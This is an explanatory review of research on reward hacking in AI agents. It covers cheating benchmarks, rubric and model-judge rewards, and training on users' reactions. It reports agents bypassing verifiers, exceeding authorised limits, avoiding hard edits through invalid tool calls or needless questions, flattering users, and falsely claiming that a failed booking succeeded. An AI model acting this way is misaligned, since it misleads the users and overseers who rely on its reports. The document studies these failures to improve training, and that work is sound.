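The AI security company Gray Swan published a reward hacking benchmark in December 2026. Its tasks let an agent either finish honestly or break a stated rule, for example by using insecure code or harming other users of a shared service. Gray Swan's announcement (2026) gives reward hacking rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for GPT-6.2 Astra. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for models from xAI and Google.

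CheatBench, a benchmark by Phan and colleagues, covers ten kinds of work, including mathematics, creative writing, board games and software. It gives much higher rates for most models.

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench, overall | CheatBench, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | between 0.7% and 9.5% | 47% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | not tested | not tested |
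| Claude Fable 5.1 | not listed | 46% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% |

Newer model versions may explain some of the difference, but GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 took both tests and also had higher cheating rates on CheatBench. A likely reason is that the Gray Swan test states its rules, while CheatBench often leaves them implicit. Phan and colleagues found that adding a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" could lower the rates substantially, but not reliably. They argue that tests with explicit rules may underestimate cheating in ordinary use.

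Cheating rates were notably low on the software tasks. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, never cheated on them but had an overall rate of 72%. Developers have probably worked hardest to prevent reward hacking in programming, and these results suggest that the improvement doesn't reliably carry over to other work. The comparison is only rough, because the categories also offer different opportunities to cheat.

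An average doesn't always show how much behaviour depends on the situation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's results on Gray Swan's benchmark by scenario. In a security exercise, Beam stayed within its authorised limits in all five attempts when it could succeed that way, but exceeded them in four of five attempts when success required it.

Even a cheating rate below 1% can matter for an agent in constant use. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan as saying that developers should therefore aim for a rate very close to zero.

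Long projects give agents more time to look for loopholes. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 large software projects with time limits of two to ten hours. In 13.8% of 1,300 attempts, the agent took at least one step towards a hack, and in 10.2% it submitted work that clearly bypassed the verifier. None of these submissions earned a reward. The rate of submitted hacks was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

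Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because an audit can miss hacks that leave no trace. Their finding that no hack earned a reward likewise covers only the hacks the audit found.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) found a far lower rate of attempts than SWE-Marathon, at 1.3% of 2,912 runs by fourteen models. The highest rate for any one model was 5.3%. Language models reviewed every run, and people checked each suspected hack. The two differ in their tasks and in how they define an attempt, so the lower rate doesn't prove that agents have improved.

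### Is reward hacking inevitable?

The Qwen Team cites Skalse and colleagues when it calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective." The theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that, under certain conditions, a proxy reward must rank some pair of policies wrongly. Training may never reach that pair, so the theorem doesn't establish that reward hacking is inevitable.

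Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments are also evidence against the view that reward hacking is inevitable. They rewarded bluffing throughout training, but the models stayed mostly honest when honest attempts received higher rewards. However, the runs were short, often about 100 steps, and much longer training might have given a different result.

The low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models show that developers can greatly reduce hacking in a finished model, at least in the situations that benchmarks cover. They are weaker evidence about what happens during training, because a developer may find a hack, repair the environment and retrain the model before release. The published rate would then measure only the retrained model.

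Reward hacking rates have not consistently fallen with each generation of models. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than current ones on matched tasks, even when the earlier models found an opportunity to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents evidence that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

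Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance. Its pre-release checks missed serious misbehaviour that later appeared in cybersecurity tests, and the company has since added tests for it. Low rates of misbehaviour on familiar kinds of test may therefore partly reflect work on those particular problems.

The Qwen Team's claim is more convincing if it applies only to a fixed verifier. In the team's experiment, the model trained on tests alone relied increasingly on shortcuts, while regular updates to the monitor kept the measured rate of shortcuts low. Developers can probably keep hacking rare as long as they find new loopholes before training makes exploiting them common. This will be hardest on tasks that the agent can almost never complete honestly, because even a shortcut that seldom works will earn more reward than real work.

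## Rubrics and model judges as rewards

A test suite can score a bug repair by checking whether the repaired function returns the right answer. A restaurant's web page, a research report or a whole new program has no test that decisive. The code for a page can run without errors and still produce an ugly layout or a booking form that does nothing.

To score this kind of work, a person or a language model writes a rubric, usually a separate one for each task. A language model, called the judge, then grades how well an attempt meets each criterion, and software combines the grades into one number, the reward.

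### A small rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the verdicts with a weighted average:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake, or pitfall, has a weight of 0.9. With these weights, a rubric for the restaurant's page might look like this:

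| Criterion | Weight | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking form works (essential) | 1.0 | no | yes |
| The menu shows prices (important) | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| The layout fits a phone (important) | 0.7 | yes | no |
| The page includes a map (optional) | 0.3 | yes | no |
| The page has no invented reviews (pitfall) | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Score | 3.6 | 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 | 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 |

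The owner would probably prefer page B, since customers can use it to book a table. But the pages get the same score, so GRPO would give them the same advantage. A higher weight for the form would break this tie, though other combinations of faults could then cancel out.

Attempts can also tie because no criterion covers the difference between them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky, so a concise answer and one padded with an irrelevant fact both get full marks.

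A developer can also show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights. This worked better overall for Gunjal and colleagues, although it makes the score harder to explain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, this method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, which has multiple-choice science questions.

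The 7% figure, from multiple-choice questions, is more reliable than the 31% from HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the 31% may come from learning to produce answers that this judge scores highly. Multiple-choice questions have known answers, so their scores depend much less on the judge.

Rubrics written to fit each question also worked better than a fixed list of general criteria. In a smaller experiment, models trained on rubrics written by a language model scored 35.9% on HealthBench when that language model was given a reference answer and 32.0% when it wasn't. Models trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, so a language model can write useful rubrics if it has good source material.

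### Ranking models and ranking attempts

*The Verification Horizon* tests how well rubric scores match human judgement of web pages. The Qwen Team used 671 tasks and pages from eight models. Each task had a checklist, with 25.9 criteria on average, and a judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10 after reading the source code and looking at screenshots. About 38% of the criteria were about whether the page's functions worked, and the rest were about content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

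The judges ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as people did. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.81 for one judge and 0.905 for the other. A related measure that the team reports implies that, of the 28 possible pairs of models, the first judge ordered four differently from people and the second ordered three differently.

Agreement was much lower when people and judges compared two models' pages for a single task. The judge with the 0.81 correlation agreed with people on 40% to 41% of these comparisons, depending on its instructions. The other judge agreed on 34% to 36%, even though it ranked the models slightly better.

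Ties probably explain part of the low figures, because if every comparison had a winner, tossing a coin would agree with people half the time. The team does not explain how it counted ties. A judge that combines about 26 scores will rarely give two pages exactly the same total, so if people could declare a draw, most of their draws would count as disagreements. If they declared draws in 45% of comparisons, for example, an agreement rate of 41% would mean that the judge picked the same winner as people in about three-quarters of the rest. The team also does not explain why it counted 15,698 comparisons when eight models and 671 tasks allow 18,788.

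The judges may therefore be better at comparing pages than the figures suggest, but nobody can tell from the published results how much better.

A judge can rank models well despite many errors because each model's position depends on hundreds of pages. Suppose a judge prefers the better model's page in only 55% of tasks, and its errors are independent. Over 671 tasks, it would still put the better model first more than 99% of the time.

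Reinforcement learning relies on individual comparisons. GRPO compares a handful of attempts by the same model at the same task, and these are probably harder to tell apart than pages by different models. Random judging errors partly average out over thousands of updates, so they mainly slow learning down, whereas consistent errors keep pushing the agent in the same direction.

Changing the judge's model or instructions hardly affected the ranking of the eight models. This is reassuring for a leaderboard, but different judges can share the same errors.

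### A judge that operates the page

When the Qwen Team trained an agent with rewards from static judges, which cannot operate the page, the agent learned to write longer and longer code. It added more CSS, which controls how a page looks, and more JavaScript, which controls what the page does, because this raised its score.

A likely reason is that a screenshot can't show whether a menu opens when someone clicks it. The instructions for the team's rubric judge leave code as the only evidence of such behaviour. Code that looks like a working menu can therefore earn credit even if the menu never opens.

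The team's interactive judge tries the page out in a browser:

1. A language model reads the task and information about the page, such as its buttons and keyboard controls, and writes a complete list of actions.
2. Software carries out the clicks, scrolling and typing, and records what happens on the screen and in the page's underlying structure.
3. A judge model scores the recording and the source code against the rubric.

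Planning all the actions in advance takes less compute than choosing each one after seeing the last result, and it keeps early mistakes from affecting later choices. But the plan can't change if something unexpected happens, such as a pop-up covering a button.

Training with this judge led to higher test scores than training with the static judges, and the length of the agent's output stayed stable. The team also used the judge to pick the best of four attempts for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This raised the score of an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus from 78 to 84 on the team's human evaluation of web pages.

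The human evaluation is good evidence that the pages improved, but the team did not compare training on attempts chosen by the interactive judge with training on attempts chosen by a static judge or at random, so the interactive judge's share of the gain is unknown. The model also rose from 1509 to 1545 on an automated benchmark with chess-style ratings. This is weaker evidence, because the interactive judge appears to supply the benchmark's scores too. When the team had the judge score the same recordings five times, the ratings of two models varied by 23 and 26 points.

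### Judges that fall for superficial cues

Long code is one of many features that can mislead a judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model stopped answering questions and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, consistently rewarded them. Some judges could also reward a single colon. The researchers then trained more robust judges on these empty answers, but this works only for tricks that someone has already found.

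In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many biases the agent is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added known biases to a judge. In each run, an answer earned a bonus of 0.5 for one superficial feature, such as praising itself, using certain words or wishing the user well. In six of the eight runs, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

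On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without an added bias. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, so a single bias could more than cancel the benefit of training. The bonus was large, and real biases may have weaker effects.

The agent started exploiting the bonus between step 68 and step 478, so a short trial run could easily miss the problem. It tended to start earlier when good answers already contained the rewarded feature. Training reinforces such a feature along with the good work, so it is especially risky to reward a feature that usually accompanies quality.

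### When the rubric leaves things out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separate a judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then used three frontier models to check the judges' verdicts.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. On medical questions, all three frontier models rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits early in training and 65% by the end. For the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer never stated, and accepted a related point in place of the required one.

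Training with a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The three frontier models compared answers from before and after this training. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

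Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing facts that an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. The trained model therefore earned more reward by adding claims, including false ones.

Language models, not people, compared the answers in this experiment. Such judges often favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is unlikely to be a simple bias. The same model's HealthBench score kept rising throughout training. But about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards answers for including things, so a higher score there, such as the one Gunjal and colleagues report, may not mean that the answers are better overall.

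### Rubrics that change during training

One response is to add criteria as new faults appear. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model compare the current agent's answers with those of an earlier version and turn any important differences into new criteria, about eight for each question. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics written by people.

They also give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of many criteria and the rubric contains only some of them. Let $g_U$ be the gradient for the true reward and $g_R$ the gradient for the rubric. Then

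$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit on the error. However, the formula assumes that the judge marks every criterion correctly, and it says nothing about new criteria that are wrong.

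*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to search the web and write reports, using rubrics that changed during training. Before training, a language model searched for material on each question and used it to write the first criteria. At every training step, the model compared the agent's latest attempts and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful discoveries, and others penalised new tricks, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score.

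The system dropped any added criterion on which every attempt got the same mark, since such a criterion doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. The agent could then stop meeting that criterion without losing reward. The system kept the original criteria, which limits this risk.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average on four report-writing benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, compared with 64.9 for OpenAI's deep research. Most of this gain did not depend on changing the rubrics. In a separate comparison, training with only the original criteria gave an average at most two points lower than training with changing rubrics.

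All four benchmarks use rubrics, so they might reward the same faults as the training did. But the agent also improved by 3.3 points on short factual questions with known answers, even though this stage of training included no such questions, so at least some of the improvement was real.

There are other ways to change the rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the evaluator together with the agent. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, a method that hides a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing.

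*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also describes a useful way to detect reward hacking. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different model family scores the same answers as the training judge. A constant bias in either judge's scores could not make one judge's scores rise while the other's fell, so a growing gap suggests that the agent is exploiting the training judge. The check would not detect an agent exploiting a weakness that both judges share.

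### Judging a whole program

A whole program written from a description is hard to judge, even by running it, because different programs can meet the same description with completely different code, and testing every feature could take hundreds of tests. The Qwen Team therefore built an evaluator agent that explores the finished repository, turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score.

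The team tested the evaluator on 104 tasks with up to four attempts each. They treated the original project's test suite as the best available measure of quality and counted how often the evaluator's top choice also had the best test score. They then revised the evaluator's instructions to correct its typical failures.

| Version | Main change | Best attempt chosen | Average loss in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
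| 1 | Run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9% | 8.6 points |
| 2 | Check that the whole program works | 63.9% | 8.8 points |
| 3 | Don't repair the code, reuse its own tests or excuse its failures | 62.4% | 8.1 points |
| 4 | Read only the parts of the code that matter | 67.4% | 8.9 points |
| 5 | Follow long lists of banned commands and extra procedures | 59.6% | 9.8 points |

The last column shows the average gap between the chosen attempt's test score and the best available one. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that moderately detailed instructions help but too much detail overwhelms the evaluator.

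This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Version 4 chose the best attempt more often than version 1, but its average loss was no smaller, so its remaining mistakes must have been worse on average. The 9.5-point gain is also only about ten tasks. In another comparison in the same paper, apparently the same model with the version 4 instructions chose the best attempt only 62.6% of the time.

The team then used an evaluator to choose training data for a smaller model. A frontier model wrote and judged 19,050 programs, and the team kept about half. The smaller model's score rose from 11.4 before training to 23.5 with the filtered programs, 21.6 with a random sample of the same size, and 24.8 with all 19,050.

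The full set's advantage came with longer training. The model trained on it scored only 21.2 after 450 steps but reached 24.8 after 600. The two smaller sets ran out at step 426. Scores for the full set moved by two to four points between checkpoints, so the filter's 1.9-point lead over the random sample could be noise. Filtering looks most useful when training compute is limited, but the evaluator also uses compute because it first has to inspect every program.

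Liu and colleagues trained KLong, the agent that reproduces machine-learning papers, with reinforcement learning on this kind of judgement. In PaperBench, the papers' own authors wrote the rubrics, but this would be impractical for thousands of training tasks. Liu and colleagues instead had an agent write a rubric tree after reading each paper and its official code. The tree divides the reproduction into parts such as experimental setup, data use and checking of results. They blocked KLong from opening the official code.

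KLong used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge during training, while PaperBench's official judge is o3-mini. This saved money and avoided training KLong directly on the official judge's scores. Using a different judge makes KLong's 6.7-point gain from reinforcement learning more convincing, although OpenAI made both judges and they may share some weaknesses.

### What reinforcement learning needs from a judge

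A judge can be good enough for filtering and still be a poor reward for reinforcement learning. A filter mainly has to keep bad attempts out of the training data. If the developer has plenty of attempts, throwing away some good ones does little harm. How the judge ranks the attempts that pass doesn't matter, because imitation training treats them all alike.

In the Qwen Team's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the best program 54.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but it worked about as well as a filter. The programs that DeepSeek scored at least 8 out of 10 had an average test result of 61.1%, compared with 59.5% for the programs that Qwen scored at least 8.

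Reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, including the mediocre ones, so the judge has to rank attempts in roughly the right order and give different scores to attempts of different quality. A strict judge that gives every attempt 2 out of 10 may be right that they are all poor, but the agent learns nothing from identical scores. *SWE-RM* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models that judge bug repairs without running them. For reinforcement learning, such a model must do more than pick the best of several repairs. It must also separate correct repairs from incorrect ones, and its confidence must match how often it is right.

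Small random differences in the judge's scores can also do harm. If eight pages are equally good but the judge gives one of them 0.73 and the rest 0.72, GRPO treats that page like a lone success among seven failures. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as LOOP does, would keep this difference small. Software checks can also replace the judge for parts of a task, such as checking whether a form sends its data. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics did better than either alone.

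Reinforcement learning differs from a single round of filtering mainly in that it changes the attempts in response to the judge. Filtered attempts come from a model that has never trained against that judge, so they exploit its weaknesses only by chance. Over thousands of reinforcement learning updates, an agent can find a rare weakness and learn to exploit it in almost every attempt. Good performance on a fixed set of examples is therefore weak evidence that a judge will remain reliable during training.

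Developers can test for this by having people compare pairs of attempts by the same agent at the same task, before training and at intervals during it. If the judge's ranking matches people's less often as the scores it gives rise, the agent is probably learning to get higher scores rather than to do the task better.

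## Users' reactions as a reward

Tests, rubrics and model judges substitute for the judgment of the person who asked for the work. That person usually reacts to the result anyway, by thanking the agent, asking it to undo a change or moving on to something else. Developers can collect these reactions and train on them.

### The case for the user as judge

*The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers. The argument has three premises: users know what they want, their reactions reveal it, and software can read those reactions at scale.

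The first premise has some experimental support. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise flawed responses from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. A language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on these conversations agreed only weakly with people's. In a cleaner test, the researchers inserted errors into good responses and simulated the feedback. When the larger model could repair an error only with feedback, a model judge preferred the repaired response just 54.6% of the time. Feedback can therefore point to faults that a model judge would overlook.

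But users who know what they want can't always tell whether they got it. A customer who asks for a refund can't see whether the agent entered the right amount in the company's database. What one user wants may also be wrong for others. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected as reasons to change the response for everyone who asks the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, for example, is adding a preference rather than reporting a fault.

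The second premise fails when people keep their opinions to themselves, as *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) points out. People may also praise something the developer doesn't want. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found users praising chatbots that went along with jailbreaks, attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Rewarding all praise would reinforce this compliance.

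A language model can label far more messages than people could, but it misreads some of them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model write sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions and then classify them. The model mistook about half of each kind for approval.

### Labelling engineers' replies

The Qwen Team tried the idea on 125,528 conversations in which senior software engineers at its company used a coding assistant for their daily work. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds, each of one message from an engineer and the assistant's full response.

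The labelling model treats each message as a possible verdict on the assistant's previous response and marks it positive, negative or neutral. It must quote the words that support its choice, and its instructions tell it to lean towards neutral when the message is ambiguous. A separate label records whether the engineer's reaction was fair. These cases come from the labelling instructions:

| Engineer's message | What had happened | Label | Fair? |
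|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a new field in a data structure | The assistant had designed the structure | positive | yes |
| Says "okay" and moves on to another test | The engineer made no comment on the last test | neutral | yes |
| Pastes an error message | The error came from running the assistant's code | negative | yes |
| Complains that the assistant can't read a file | Another program had locked the file | negative | no |
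| Approves a function after a glance | The function calls itself forever | positive | no |

Keeping the two labels separate lets developers discard unfair complaints and avoid treating mistakenly approved work as a good example. The model labeled 98.9% of reactions fair and about 0.8% of complaints unfair. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same model assigns both labels and receives only summaries of the assistant's tool calls, so it could easily miss the fault when an engineer approves broken code.

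Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about faulty execution, 21.1% about misunderstandings, and 6.3% about the assistant doing more than the engineer had asked, a problem that tests often miss.

A neutral message isn't evidence of success, because an engineer who moves on may be satisfied or may not have looked at the result yet. Methods that learn from follow-up messages without labelling them first have the same limit. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), follow-ups unrelated to the model's response produced advantages close to zero.

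### Training on approval and rejection

The Qwen Team trained on these labels with a version of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a method that needs only a good or bad label for each response, not a pair of responses to compare. The team applied it to spans. A span $S$ is the assistant's response to one request, and training tracks how much more likely the model has become to write it:

$$r_\theta(S)=\sum_{t\in S}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

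Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $x$ is the context and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token in the response. At the start the two models are identical, so $r_\theta(S)$ is zero. Training raises $r_\theta(S)$ for responses that engineers approved and lowers it for those they rejected, relative to a running average over all labelled spans. This effect weakens once a span's value is far from that average. The model learns from neutral responses by ordinary imitation.

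The experiment uses offline preference training rather than live reinforcement learning. The model learns from logged conversations and gets no feedback from engineers on new responses it generates. It therefore has little opportunity to learn to win approval with worse work, so the experiment doesn't test the team's claim that user feedback is relatively robust.

Compared with imitating every response in the same conversations, the method raised the score from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark.

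Plain imitation also copies the rejected responses, but this does not seem to explain the difference. When the team left those responses out of imitation training, the average score on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Reducing their weight by a fifth instead raised the score to 44.4%. Rejected responses apparently contain a lot of useful work, such as finding the right file before making a bad edit.

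The size of the improvement is less certain, because the team used benchmark scores to choose the best checkpoint and settings. Across three strengths of the preference signal, the method's average on those benchmarks ranged from 43.8% to 47.8%. With the lowest-scoring setting, its lead over imitation would have been two points instead of six. SWE-bench scores also come from tests, so they show that engineers' reactions contain information about correct code, but they don't measure whether engineers would prefer working with the new model.

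### Training on live use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its models on users' reactions to them. It began with Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28=1.01$), so the benefit was mainly fewer unwanted suggestions.

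The company later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate in training than the programmer is. Cursor therefore releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from its use, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It checks the new version on benchmarks before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is updating.

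The account doesn't describe the full reward, but part of it depends on the model's edits. In live comparisons of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, Cursor measured them itself, and the account gives no margins of error. An agent can also improve some of these measures by avoiding difficult edits.

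Composer learned to avoid difficult work in two ways. Cursor originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

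Suppose a good edit gets a reward of 1, a bad edit gets −1, and a question gets 0. On a task where the agent succeeds 30% of the time, attempting the edit gets an average reward of $0.3-0.7=-0.4$, so training favours asking a question even when the request is clear. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the change and adjusted the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, since real users want their work done. This is partly right, because a user who receives questions instead of code has a reason to complain. But the reward still encouraged Cursor's model to ask questions, even though users could complain, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring editing rates.

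### When approval rewards flattery

Programmers can often run the code before they react, whereas people who use a chatbot for conversation or advice tend to react to how a response feels.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions from users. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Continued use matters to the company, but people can keep using a product that isn't good for them.

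Before the reward model was used to train the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with real changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. Training the chatbot on those scores raised the rate by up to 28% in a live test, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot started ending messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

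OpenAI had a more serious failure with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

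The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

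The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The case is therefore good evidence that rewarding approval can contribute to flattery, but not that the ratings alone caused it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

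### Errors the user cannot see

Even a careful and honest user will approve a failure that looks like a success. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to book tickets for simulated users with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the tool's output, and they gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

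The same researchers trained a model to act as a therapist for users who wanted approval for harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such approval, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users could easily hide this behaviour. The users were other language models, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often real users would reinforce it.

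Kongsilp found that sincere thanks can be a bad reward even when the agent doesn't try to elicit them. An agent with 1.7 billion weights served 30 simulated customers a day. Each night, it trained on the conversations in which a separate model judged the customer satisfied. In 80% of the conversations it trained on, the agent had failed, but the customer, who could not see the company's database, had thanked it. Over 30 days, the agent's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

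False approval explains only part of this decline, because training on conversations that had really succeeded also lowered the rate, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where agents trained on real successes ended at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions ended at 2%.

Reactions worked better in a simulated shop where the user knew whether the purchase was right. After two weeks, four of five agents scored between 53 and 60, compared with 63 for agents trained on the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single polite reaction to a failure on its first night. By day 60 the other four had also fallen, to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their training examples were good. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but the agents had only about two examples a day because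 clear approval was rare.

### Learning from consequences

Users' opinions might matter less if an agent could learn from the measured consequences of its actions. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose rewards of this kind, which they call grounded rewards. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. Silver and Sutton argue that when people score an action before seeing its effects, the agent can't discover strategies that those people undervalue.

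A person's report can also be a grounded reward if it describes a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good. By this standard, an edit that stays in a programmer's code is a better signal than a thumbs-up from someone who has read advice but not yet tried it.

It is hard to choose which consequences the reward should count. Suppose a user wants to get fitter and the reward depends mostly on daily steps. The agent could get a higher reward by telling the user to keep walking even when injured. Adding heart rate and sleep would help, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each measure, and all three can change for reasons unrelated to the agent's advice.

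Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to select and combine measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would adjust the network over time, so a small amount of feedback could guide a large amount of learning. This should correct mistakes that the user notices. But satisfaction remains the final standard, so flattery and hidden errors could still distort the reward. Their proposal is a sketch without experiments, and they acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

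### Delay and privacy

Measured consequences often arrive late. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect longer waits as agents take on bigger tasks in the background. Each reaction would then give more information about the finished result, but there would be fewer reactions. A fault in a program may take months to appear. If the model is updated every five hours, even a complaint that arrives after a week is about a version more than thirty updates old, and the current model may no longer make that mistake.

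Waiting for consequences also requires monitoring people for longer. Silver and Sutton's health assistant would track sleep, activity and diet for months, and live training on code exposes the work of programmers and their employers. Kongsilp's agents were small enough to learn on a user's device, which would keep the data private, but their skills faded or collapsed.

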